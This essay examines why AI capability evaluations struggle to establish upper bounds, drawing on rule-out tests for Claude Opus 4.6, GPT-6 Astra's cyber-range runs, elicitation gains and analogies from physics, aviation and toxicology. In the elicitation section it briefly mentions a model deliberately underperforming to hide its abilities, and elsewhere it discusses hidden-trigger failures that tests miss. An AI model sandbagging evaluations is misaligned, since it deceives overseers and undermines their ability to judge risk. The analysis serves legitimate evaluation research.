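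Statistics can turn a run of failures into an upper limit, but a narrow one. Suppose evaluators draw 300 independent hacking tasks at random from a large collection, and the model fails all of them. If its true success rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^300. Setting that probability to 5% gives

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

If a model fails all 300 attempts at a task, evaluators can put its success rate below about 1% with 95% confidence, because a model with a higher rate would fail 300 times in a row less than 5% of the time. This follows from the rule of three, which says that if an event never occurs in n trials, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/n. The 3 approximates the natural logarithm of 20, which is 1/0.05. The same calculation bounds the rate of harmful answers from a model that refuses every harmful request in a test.

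A success rate of 1% may still be too high if an attacker can keep trying. The last column of this table gives the probability of at least one success in 100 independent attempts when the true rate equals the limit.

| Trials without a success | Upper limit on the rate (95% confidence) | Chance of a success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

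An upper limit on a model's failure rate applies only to tasks drawn in the same way as the test tasks. Suppose a model gives harmful answers whenever a prompt contains an unusual trick, and only then. If the trick appears in one in 10,000 of the prompts a test samples from, a test with 300 random prompts would miss the problem 97% of the time. The evaluators would correctly report a failure rate below 1%, but an attacker who knew the trick would succeed on every attempt.

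More trials would not help if all of them used a poor setup. Three thousand failures with a confusing prompt are strong evidence that the model rarely if ever succeeds with that prompt, but almost no evidence about how often it would succeed with a better one.

### Certifying a whole family of tasks

The rule of three gives an average over one collection of tasks. Regulators often want to make broader claims, for example that a model is reliable in every hospital or never makes a certain kind of mistake. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) shows when a finite number of tests can support such claims.

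One formal definition of capability starts with a family of tasks. Each task has a source of questions and a rule for judging the answers, so each model produces a distribution of results on it, such as 80% right and 20% wrong. A capability is any quantity that depends only on these distributions across the whole family, such as the model's error rate on each task or its error rate on the worst one. For addition, the family contains every pair of whole numbers, and no test set could include them all. An evaluation method succeeds if its estimate is within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ, whichever model it tests.

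Under this definition, evaluators must say which tasks a claim covers. The definition also treats the model as fixed, so a model with new tools or extra training counts mathematically as a different model, and even a valid certificate for the original would not cover it.

#### Averages in several settings

Suppose a regulator wants to know a model's error rate in each of m settings, to within ε. In the worst case, results in one setting give no information about the others, so the evaluator has to measure each separately. Wu and colleagues prove that the number of trials must then grow at least in proportion to m/ε². With a margin of 5 percentage points, 1/ε² is 400, so ten unrelated settings need some multiple of 4,000 trials. Halving the margin would quadruple the number. Estimating only the worst setting's error rate would take no fewer trials, because the evaluator does not know in advance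 which setting is the worst.

The evaluator can do much better if the settings overlap. For example, one hospital's questions might be 80% routine and 20% complex, and another's the reverse. The evaluator can run one set of trials on an even mix and reweight the results to estimate the error rate at each hospital. If the model gets 10% of routine questions and 40% of complex ones wrong, its error rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16% at the first hospital and 34% at the second.

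The paper measures overlap with a quantity V. For any shared pool of questions q and setting i, the mismatch between them is

Σ (pᵢ(z) − q(z))² / q(z)

where the sum runs over the kinds of question z, and pᵢ(z) and q(z) are their shares in the setting and the pool. V is the largest mismatch across the settings when the evaluator chooses the best possible pool. It is 0.36 for the two hospitals, and it would be 99 for 100 settings that had no kinds of question in common. The number of trials that is enough grows in proportion to

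(1 + V) × log(m/δ) / ε²

When the settings overlap a lot, adding more of them has little downside, since only the logarithm of m grows. The method also extends to some infinite collections of settings. It works for any model because it relies on random sampling and not on how the model arrives at its answers.

A regulator would still need to know the mix of questions in every setting, and the pool would have to contain every kind of question that matters. That is realistic for a model that answers patients' questions at known hospitals, but much harder for a general-purpose model whose developer leaves its uses open.

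#### Correctness on every case

No similar method exists for claims about every case. The paper proves this for Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple yes-or-no operations. A circuit takes an input of n bits and outputs 1 if the model fails on that input. The evaluator can ask for the output on any inputs but cannot look inside the circuit, and has to estimate how many of the 2^n possible inputs lead to failure.

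The proof compares a model that never fails with one that fails only on a block of 2M + 1 consecutive inputs, hidden at a random position. If the evaluator asks T questions, the chance that any of them falls in the block is at most T(2M + 1)/2^n. When that bound is no more than a quarter, the faulty model answers every question correctly at least three-quarters of the time.

If the model answers every test question correctly, the evaluator cannot tell whether its true number of failures is 0 or 2M + 1, and any single estimate is more than M away from at least one of these. If the two models are equally likely, the evaluator is wrong by more than M at least 3/8 of the time. Choosing each question based on earlier answers does not help, because those answers are all correct. Even a simple model can contain the hidden block of failures, since its circuit only has to check whether the input lies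 between two numbers.

For example, there are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit inputs. If a model failed on 201 consecutive inputs, an evaluator who asked a billion questions would miss every failure at least 82% of the time.

The theorem is consistent with the rule of three. The model in the example fails on fewer than one input in five billion, so random tests would correctly show that its failure rate is tiny. The theorem matters when a single failure is unacceptable or when someone is looking for the rare inputs that cause one. An evaluator who only wants to claim that the model almost never fails on ordinary inputs can ignore it.

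The theorem shows only that no question-and-answer test works for every circuit of a given size, including those whose failures are as hard to find as possible. Real models are trained, and training may not produce failures that are so hard to find. Wu and colleagues expect similar results for neural networks but have not proved them.

#### Assumptions that would help

The theorem does not apply if the evaluator assumes something about how tested and untested cases are connected. The paper's example is a model that always computes a parity function, which checks a fixed set of bits and reports whether an odd number of them are 1. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so if the model has learned the wrong one, each random question has a 50% chance of revealing the error. The chance that 20 random questions all fail to reveal it is less than one in a million.

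A weaker assumption would also be enough. If every possible flaw affected at least 1% of inputs, 300 random trials would find any given flaw with 95% probability. This assumption might be reasonable for arithmetic if evaluators knew that the model followed a single procedure. It is much less plausible for a language model's safeguards, because an unusual phrase can trigger a harmful answer while affecting only a tiny share of possible prompts.

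Evaluators could also examine the model's internal workings, since the theorem applies only when they rely on its answers alone. If they could prove from those workings that the model follows the right rule, they would not need to test every case.

Another option is to restrict what the system accepts. A machine that takes only 20-bit commands has about a million possible inputs, and an evaluator could test them all. L Rudolf L made a similar suggestion in 2024, that if nobody can guarantee an AI system will behave well in a certain situation, its operators can try to keep it out of that situation. The proof then has to cover the controls around the model instead of the model itself, and those controls are often simpler.

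### How elicitation overturns failures

Even a perfect theory of sampling would not solve the problem of elicitation, which is finding the setup in which a model does best. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that tests can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. They point out that nobody has a principled way to tell whether evaluators have found a model's best performance.

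The benchmark CyberSecEval 2 includes tests of whether a model can exploit buffer overflows, a common type of security flaw in which a program writes more data than its memory space can hold. In the original tests, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of these flaws. Project Naptime, a research effort, then gave the same model a different scaffold, and the model exploited 71% with one attempt at each flaw and 100% with several.

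Allowing several attempts could explain most of the last increase, but the rise from 5% to 71% is harder to dismiss. A regulator who took the original 5% as an upper bound would have been wrong by at least 66 points, even though the model had not changed.

Further training can have the same effect. The UK AI Security Institute tested one version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview and later received a newer version, which became the first model to complete both of the simulated networks the institute was then using for hacking tests. The earlier result was correct for the version tested but a poor guide to what the model would do after more training.

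Barnett and Thiergart make a partial exception for misuse by people, where what matters is the highest success rate that attackers can reach, not the highest over all possible setups. If evaluators are better than any likely attacker at getting dangerous help from a model, their failure is good evidence that attackers would fail too. Evaluators can have advantages, such as access to a version without safety training, but they lose much of this edge if someone steals the model's weights or the developer publishes them. They are also unlikely to outdo a government with large resources, whose abilities they can only guess at.

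A model may also underperform on purpose, and then even expert evaluators could mistake its low score for a lack of ability.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a failed test alone is not strong evidence that a model lacks a capability. This is right for near misses because, as they note, a model that barely fails at each part of a dangerous task might close the gap by learning from examples in its prompt. The argument is weaker when a model fails by a wide margin. If a model cannot write a ten-line program under any of dozens of setups, few people would worry that a new prompt will let it take over a bank's computers. Failure on a much easier task can therefore be better evidence of an upper bound on a model's abilities than failure on the dangerous task itself. AI companies have built safety thresholds on this idea.

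### Ruling out a threshold for Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, defined as the ability to fully automate the job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. If it had, Anthropic's policy required a detailed case identifying the main risks from a model pursuing harmful goals of its own and explaining how the company had reduced them.

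Anthropic had been using "rule-out" tests for such decisions. A model that could do a researcher's whole job should also be able to do short research tasks, so a model that fails the short tasks cannot do the job. This reasoning holds if the job requires those tasks and the evaluators have elicited the model's abilities well. If a model passes the short tasks, the test cannot show whether it can do the job.

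Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 states that the model had saturated most of the automated tests for this threshold, so they no longer helped rule out that the model had reached it. On one test of optimizing machine learning code, the model performed more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold as with the standard one. To find the model's best results, Anthropic tested several versions from different stages of training, including some without safety training. In most tests of this kind, it reported the highest score from 30 trials, which is still only a lower bound on what the model can do.

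#### A survey of 16 people

The company then relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. According to the system card, none of them believed Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher with current or near-future scaffolding. Some thought it already could if the scaffolding were powerful enough.

METR examined the survey at Anthropic's invitation. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the lowest answer available to staff was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who chose it might have put the probability at 1% or at 45%. Five of the 16 respondents had at first given a higher answer. Anthropic followed up and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more skeptical, though one of the five never directly answered the question. METR also objected that the survey's title and wording might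 have encouraged answers that favored ruling the threshold out.

The sample was also small. Even if all 16 had said no without any follow-up, and they were a random sample of qualified staff, up to 17% of all such staff could still have disagreed, at 95% confidence. A larger survey would narrow that range, but it would still measure only what employees believe about the model. METR's earlier research on software developers led it to doubt that people accurately judge how AI affects their own work.

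METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without credible reports of the model automating any dangerous field. Public use is in effect a huge search for better setups, so the lack of such reports is more convincing than a survey. However, this evidence arrives only after the model's release. Ruling out full automation also would not rule out the risk that a model greatly speeds up AI research. METR pointed out that this could happen before a model could do the whole job, for example if it carried out all the experiments while people chose the direction.

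Anthropic said it was getting harder to rule out a capability with confidence. It had already committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every frontier model more capable than the previous one, Opus 4.5, as if such models had crossed the threshold. This is a sensible response to weak evidence, because the precaution no longer depends on proving that the model lacks an ability.

#### Biological weapons

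Anthropic got a clearer negative result for biology from a trial in which experts with doctorates wrote laboratory instructions for reconstructing a difficult virus. Graders counted up to 18 critical failures, or errors serious enough to ruin the work, in each set of instructions. Anthropic would have treated an average below 1.8 as a warning sign, a limit it had lowered from 4.5 after consulting experts. The group that worked with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, well above both limits.

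The gap is wide enough to make this better evidence of an upper bound than the survey is. But the experts had three days for the task, while an earlier group, which used Opus 4.5 and averaged 5.6, had four. Anthropic suggests the difference in time may partly explain the difference in scores. If so, a determined group with several months might do better still. Opus 4.6 was also the first Anthropic model to pass all six rule-out thresholds on a set of short computational biology tasks. As a result, Anthropic reported "a substantial degree of uncertainty" about ruling out the biological threshold.

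#### A time horizon with a distant upper limit

METR's own suite also had too few hard tasks to measure Opus 4.6's time horizon precisely. The model succeeded on over 80% of the tasks, so the estimate depended heavily on the few long tasks it might still fail. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours, with an upper confidence limit of more than 60 hours.

Adding hard tasks helps. When METR increased the number of tasks that take people at least 8 hours from 14 to 31, the upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate (METR, 2026). But such tasks are expensive. Evaluators would have to pay for 3,200 hours of expert work to time two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks, and the next models might solve those tasks soon after they were ready.

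The statistical method and the choice of tasks also affect the estimate. METR (2026) analyzed its own assumptions and found that fitting other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. Excluding public tasks would cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to about 7 hours.

The limit of more than 60 hours allows for the chance that METR's tasks were unusually hard or easy for the model, but not for the possibility that someone will find a better scaffold, so it is not an upper bound on the model's capability. Regulators could easily mistake it for one, because a confidence interval and a safety case can both include a number called an "upper bound".

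### When a company cannot rule a capability out

OpenAI faced a similar decision about hacking in August 2026. Its policy defines a "Critical" level, which a model reaches if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. After a few days of internal tests on an upcoming model called Astra, the company concluded that it could not rule this level out. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI then tightened security around the model, paused internal work that did not meet the new requirements, and monitored every use of the model as an agent, including in training.

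OpenAI did not wait for proof that Astra could do these things. Under this kind of rule, weak evidence leads to more caution, whereas under a rule that requires a demonstration, it is a reason to carry on. The disadvantage is that some models will face expensive restrictions they do not need. To justify placing a less capable model below the threshold, as it had done with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI would also still need something like an upper bound on its capabilities.

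### A cyber range that one generation could not solve

A negative result can quickly become outdated, as a public test showed in December 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network that AI models try to break into. Unlike an easier range that a model had first completed in April, Zero Energy had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every run they completed.

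Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute spent five months building the range with a security firm, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50. The institute's chief executive had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

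If the 12 runs were independent, GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on this range is above about 78% with 95% confidence, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. The 11 successes for GPT-6 Astra are slightly weaker evidence because they exclude runs that did not finish.

The lower bound applies to the conditions of the test. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The result therefore shows that the model could compromise a well-protected network without human help when nobody was defending it, but not that a member of the public could use the released model to break into a real company.

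GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are more informative now that newer models have succeeded, because those successes make it unlikely that the range was impossible or the test software was faulty. But they do not show that GPT-5.6 Sol would also fail with a better scaffold. And if it had failed ten out of ten independent attempts, for example, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

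The range no longer provides any evidence of an upper bound for the two Astra models, because a model that wins every time might be barely good enough or far better than it needs to be. Other tests still contain tasks that GPT-6 Astra could not do. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, the model solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges in one suite, which involve finding unknown flaws in real products, but none of the "Elite" ones. This rules out very little, since it applies only to that set of challenges and Irregular's setup. Constantin reports that the UK institute considers its own results consistent with a "Critical" rating for the same model.

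Many companies' safety policies assume that weaker warning signs will appear before a dangerous capability does, leaving time to prepare. Barnett and Thiergart object that this time may be too short, or that the warning sign and the danger may arrive together. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol had no successes and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, so anyone who tracked only those two models would have had no warning.

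Tests with a wider spread of difficulty gave some early warning. GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved 17% of Irregular's Hard challenges and succeeded 27% of the time on Irregular's tests of complete attacks, where GPT-6 Astra later reached 59%. Tests that current models sometimes pass are therefore more useful for early warning than tests that every model fails, even though universal failure looks more reassuring.

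## How other sciences set strict bounds

Physicists can put firm upper limits on the rates of events that nobody has seen. In the 2024 exchange with Apollo's researchers, L Rudolf L said that biologists would like as many upper bounds as physicists have, but they study messier things. L Rudolf L added that governments still make policy when biologists start talking about a new coronavirus.

Whether scientists can state a strict bound depends only partly on how messy their subject is. They also need reason to think that they would have noticed an exception, or that none will arise in practice. Physicists, aircraft engineers, toxicologists and cryptographers rely on different reasons, and AI evaluators can use only some of them.

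### Counting proton decays that did not happen

Several theories of particle physics predict that protons eventually decay. In one predicted decay, a proton turns into a positron and a neutral pion, a short-lived particle that breaks up into two gamma rays. *Search for proton decay via p→e+π0 and p→μ+π0* (Takenaka, Abe and colleagues, 2020) reports a search for this decay in data the Super-Kamiokande detector collected between 1996 and 2018. The detector is a tank of 50,000 tons of very pure water, about 1,000 meters under a mountain in Japan. Thousands of light sensors record the faint rings of light that fast charged particles produce in the water.

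The search found no decays. To turn this into a limit, suppose that the true decay rate would lead to μ detected decays on average over the whole search. Because decays are rare and independent, the probability of detecting none is e^(−μ). Setting that probability to 10% gives

e^(−μ) = 0.1, so μ = ln 10 ≈ 2.3

If the true average were higher than 2.3, the physicists would have had less than a 10% chance of seeing no events, so they can conclude with 90% confidence that it is below 2.3. The rule of three is the same calculation at 95% confidence.

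The average μ depends on how long protons live. If N protons have an average lifetime τ that is much longer than the search time t, about Nt/τ of them decay during the search. The detector picks up a share ε of these, so

μ = Ntε / τ, and therefore τ > Ntε / 2.3

A water molecule contains ten protons, which means that 1,000 tons of water contain about 3.34 × 10^32. The search was equivalent to watching 450,000 tons of water for one year, or about 1.5 × 10^35 protons for one year. The physicists' selection rules would have kept about 38% of real decays. This gives

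τ > (1.5 × 10^35 × 0.38) / 2.3 ≈ 2.5 × 10^34 years

The published limit is 2.4 × 10^34 years, more than a trillion trillion times the age of the universe. It comes from a fuller calculation that allows for uncertainty in the efficiency and the other inputs.

Physicists can get such a long limit from 22 years of data because all protons are alike, so watching 10^34 of them for ten years is as informative as watching one for 10^35 years. The limit has grown with the amount of data. In 1998, *Search for Proton Decay via p→e+π0 in a Large Water Cherenkov Detector* (Shiozawa, Viren and colleagues) reported a limit of 1.6 × 10^33 years from the same detector. The later search used about 18 times as much data and produced a limit 15 times as long.

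The bound is strict because the physicists know how likely they were to see a decay if one had occurred. They look for a positron and a pion that fly off in opposite directions with a combined energy matching the mass of a proton, as theory predicts. Takenaka and colleagues simulated many such decays, applied the same selection rules to them as to the real data, and counted how many passed. They also estimated how far off that count could be. The search would have missed more than 60% of decays, but this does little harm because the calculation corrects for it. AI evaluators may miss a smaller share of what they look for, but they can't correct for it because they don't know how large that share is.

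Physicists also have to know how often other events look like a decay. Neutrinos from the atmosphere sometimes produce similar patterns of light, and the team expected 0.59 such events in this search. In a parallel search for decays into a muon and a pion, it expected 0.94 and found one. When the average is 0.94, at least one event turns up 61% of the time, so the one event was not evidence of a decay. AI evaluators have an easier task here, because one genuine success proves that a model can do something.

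The limit covers only the kinds of decay that the physicists looked for. If protons decay in some other way, their lifetime could be shorter than the limit.

Scientists can also set a limit by measuring something that does happen. KATRIN, an experiment in Germany, measures the energies of electrons from the decay of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. Each decay divides a fixed amount of energy mainly between an electron and a neutrino. If the neutrino has mass, slightly less energy is available to the electron, which changes the pattern of electron energies near the maximum. *Direct neutrino-mass measurement based on 259 days of KATRIN data* (2024) reports an upper limit on the neutrino's mass of 0.45 electronvolts at 90% confidence, based on 36 million electrons. That limit is less than a millionth of the mass of an electron. Physicists can set it because they can calculate from theory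 how much any given mass would change the pattern. AI evaluators have no theory from which to calculate how much a given dangerous ability would change a benchmark score.

### The airplane analogy

Apollo's post presented aviation as an example of a field with mature testing. L Rudolf L replied that airplanes are safe because engineers know the conditions in which airplanes will fly, design for those conditions and keep airplanes out of others, not because someone has proved that no dangerous situation exists. But L Rudolf L also saw a weakness in applying this approach to AI. A few variables, such as temperature, pressure and speed, describe most of what matters about an airplane's surroundings, whereas people use language models in situations that differ in very many ways.

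Apollo's researchers thought this misrepresented their view. They meant a bound on the failure rate under stated conditions, for example that the material of a wing breaks on average once in 10 million flight miles within a certain temperature range. They agreed that airplanes are simpler, but wanted evaluators to try to capture most of the variation in how people use AI, even if this required more complicated tests.

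Another participant pointed out that airlines want a different kind of guarantee, one of minimum performance. They want to know that an airplane can safely fly a certain distance, but they do not need to know what distance it could never exceed.

The analogy works for a hospital that wants a model to answer patients' questions reliably. Much like an airline, the hospital needs a minimum performance under conditions that it partly controls. A regulator who worries that a model could help someone build a weapon has to rule out success under conditions chosen by an attacker, who has no reason to stay within set limits as pilots normally do when they follow the flight manual.

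Much of aviation safety depends on those limits. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains how manufacturers can show that an airplane's systems are safe. The systems must work throughout the range of conditions in the flight manual, including emergency procedures, and in any weather the airplane can reasonably be expected to meet. The more severe a failure would be, the less likely it must be. Catastrophic failures must have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour, and no single fault may cause one.

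The FAA does not ask for a probability when it cannot describe the conditions well enough. Evacuations depend on so many factors that it exempts certain emergency equipment from the numerical requirement and asks for particular design features or demonstrations instead. It also considers calculating how often crews and mechanics make mistakes infeasible at present. This supports L Rudolf L's doubts about AI, because the ways people use a language model are probably at least as hard to list as the ways an evacuation can go.

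### Why testing cannot establish one failure in a billion hours

A limit of one failure in a billion hours is less excessive than it may seem. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 airplanes would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Each airplane also has many systems that could fail this way.

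Testers would need about 3 billion hours without a failure to establish this rate with 95% confidence, according to the rule of three. Testing 100 copies of the system continuously would take more than 3,400 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated the testing time for a requirement ten times as strict, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets that requirement fails once in 10 billion hours on average.

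| Copies on test | Expected time until the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Littlewood and Strigini also calculated how much someone with no prior opinion of a program can learn from a period of perfect operation. If the program has run for t₀ hours without a failure, the probability that it will run for at least another t hours is

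t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing, but only about a one-in-a-million chance of running another billion. To have an even chance of a billion more, it must already have run for a billion. Testers can rely on a shorter run only if they were confident in the program beforehand, and then most of their final confidence comes from that earlier belief.

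Fixing faults as they appear does not solve the problem, because testers tend to find the most frequent faults first. Later faults take longer to find, and removing them helps less. Littlewood and Strigini describe a military-style command and control program. After 40 failures, total testing time was 22 times the program's estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

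Engineers can make hardware very reliable by installing several copies of a part. The equivalent in software is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version is wrong once in a million runs and the versions fail independently, the probability that at least two fail on the same run is about

3 × (10^−6)² = 3 × 10^−12

Teams that write the same program separately still make related mistakes, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, researchers ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than they would expect if the versions failed independently. Testing also cannot establish that versions fail independently when failures are very rare. If two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal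 it, and engineers who assumed independence could underestimate the danger a thousandfold.

AI developers who put several safeguards around a model should be careful for the same reason. If each of three filters misses one harmful request in 100, multiplying the rates gives a one-in-a-million chance that a harmful request gets past all three. But a request strange enough to get past one filter may well get past the others too.

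#### What regulators accept instead

The FAA accepts a process called development assurance for systems too complex to test exhaustively. The manufacturer identifies the requirements, checks that they are complete and correct, and verifies that the design meets them. It also has to show that the design keeps faults from spreading. The process has to be more rigorous when a failure would be more serious.

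Evidence about how people built a system does not establish its failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini quote an avionics software standard that sets no numerical limit on software errors, because no available method would give enough confidence in the result. In their view, such rules seem to require a very low failure rate but, because nobody can prove that rate, certify software by another, insufficient method.

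They prefer instead to design the surroundings so that less depends on the software. Guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry told engineers never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed to be safer than that also had to have separate protection.

Engineers can also build in a margin, for example by making a bridge strong enough for twice its heaviest expected load. This works because a slightly heavier load has a slightly larger effect on steel. Software lacks this continuity, since a program can handle a million inputs correctly and fail on another that differs by one character. Language models share the problem to some degree, as small changes to prompts can have large effects.

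A developer's track record is also weaker evidence than it seems. If a method has worked on n products out of n, someone who began with no opinion of it should put the chance that it will work on the next one at

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

After ten successes, the probability of another is 92%. An AI company whose tests had correctly cleared ten models would therefore have an 8% chance of being wrong about the next one, even if that model resembled the others. If the next model were much more capable, the record would be weaker evidence.

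### Margins in toxicology and action in epidemics

Toxicologists cannot give people harmful doses to find out where the danger starts, so they usually begin with animals. They look for the no-observed-adverse-effect level, the highest dose in a study at which they find no significant increase in harm. Suppose groups of ten rats receive 0, 5, 20 or 80 milligrams of a chemical per kilogram of body weight each day. If only the rats on 80 milligrams suffer more liver damage than the untreated group, the level is 20 milligrams.

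A dose of 20 milligrams may still be harmful. If none of the ten rats on that dose had liver damage, the true rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The method also rewards poor studies, because harm is harder to detect in smaller groups, so they tend to produce a higher level.

The benchmark dose, a newer method, avoids this problem. Toxicologists fit a curve to the results from all the groups and estimate the dose that causes a small, chosen effect, often a 10% increase in risk. They then use the lower confidence limit for that dose. A small study has a wider confidence interval, so it usually gives a more cautious figure.

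Regulators next divide by a safety factor, traditionally 100. This is a factor of ten for the possibility that people are more sensitive than the animals, multiplied by another ten for differences among people. If the lower limit for the benchmark dose were 5 milligrams per kilogram, the acceptable daily intake would be 0.05 milligrams per kilogram, or 3 milligrams for a 60-kilogram person. Regulators often use a larger factor when data are missing.

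The factor of 100 is a convention based on experience, and it can fail. Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors prescribed to pregnant women in the late 1950s, caused severe birth defects at doses far below those that rats tolerate.

AI companies use a similar approach when they set a warning level well below the level they consider dangerous, as Anthropic did in its trial on reconstructing a virus. Toxicologists, however, have compared the effects of many chemicals on animals and people. Evaluators have little data on how much a better setup can improve a model's results. In the buffer overflow tests, a new scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate 14-fold, more than a safety factor of ten would have covered.

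When a new virus appears, epidemiologists often have to give advice before anyone can calculate a reliable margin. A central quantity is the reproduction number R, the average number of people each infected person infects. An outbreak grows if R is above 1, and a government has to prevent more than a share 1 − 1/R of infections to stop it. Early estimates of R for COVID-19 were mostly between about 2 and 4, so the required share was somewhere between half and three-quarters.

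Nobody could give a strict upper bound on R, partly because it depends on how people behave and partly because later variants of the virus spread more easily. But the estimates were clearly above 1, which was reason enough to act. Governments could adjust their measures as the data improved.

Acting without a bound can also turn out to be a mistake. In 1976 the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu that never spread widely, and ended the campaign after some of them developed a rare nerve disorder. The episode is a reason for governments to choose reversible measures and watch for side effects, though it does not show that they should wait for strict bounds.

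### Security and unproved assumptions

Computer security has the same asymmetry as tests of dangerous capabilities. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) argues that a successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure. A system with no known flaws might be secure, or attackers might not have found its flaws yet.

Herley is mainly interested in how this affects security advice. Suppose an expert says that any six-letter password is insecure. Herley had used one at a large online store for 15 years without trouble, but that does not refute the claim, because a break-in could still come tomorrow. New attacks can justify more precautions, but no observation can show that an old one is unnecessary, so precautions accumulate.

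AI safety rules could develop in the same way. If OpenAI restricts a model because it cannot rule out a dangerous ability, a year without incidents will not prove that the restrictions were unnecessary. Adding time limits to predictions would partly solve this problem, because Herley's argument applies only to predictions without them. An evaluator who predicts that outsiders will get a model to complete a certain hacking task within six months can be proved wrong, and a record of such predictions would show how much to trust the evaluator's warnings.

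Cryptographers prove theorems about security, but these don't remove the asymmetry because, as Herley points out, the proofs start from assumptions about what attackers can and cannot do. A typical proof shows that anyone who could break a system could also solve a certain mathematical problem quickly. The proof guarantees security only if that problem is hard, and for most widely used systems nobody has proved that it is.

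Cryptographers measure a system's strength by the amount of computation the best known attack needs. If an attacker has to try 2^128 keys and can test a billion billion per second, trying them all takes about 11 trillion years. If someone finds a shortcut that reduces the number of keys to try to 2^88, the same attacker needs less than ten years.

In the 2024 exchange, one participant suggested a similar measure for AI models. Evaluators would report how much computation the best known method needed to make a model produce harmful output, and could then compare models and attacks on one scale. The participant acknowledged that there might always be an undiscovered method that needed less computation. The figure would therefore bound only known methods, like the figures in cryptography.

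#### What happened to hardness assumptions in 2026

AI models made these assumptions look less safe in 2026. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's researchers used Claude Mythos Preview in July to find two new attacks, neither of which affected systems in use. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other worked against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind.

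The HAWK result was also easier for other people to check than the AES result. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that anyone could run the HAWK attack against a weaker version of the scheme in a few hours and see whether it recovered the keys. The AES result was a subtler speedup. A computer-checked proof can help in such cases, but experts still have to check that the theorem means what people think it means.

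In October, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), which refutes two well-known hypotheses about the speed of algorithms. An internal Anthropic model had produced the original proof. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. Simple methods take about n² steps, and many researchers believed that no method could improve on the exponent 2. The new algorithm has an exponent of 1.9992. The other hypothesis was that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n places requires an exponent of 3, which the paper lowers to 2.9995.

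The practical gain is tiny. For a list of a billion numbers, the lower exponent saves less than 2% of the steps, even if each step takes no longer than before. But researchers had used the two hypotheses to derive limits for many other problems. For example, they had proved that a certain comparison of two tree-shaped structures can't be done in much less than cubic time unless finding shortest routes can. That theorem is still correct, but it is no longer a reason to think the comparison is hard.

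Widely used encryption does not depend on these two hypotheses, but some of it has weaknesses too. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, have always existed and are not an immediate threat to the public. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies will not publish their methods.

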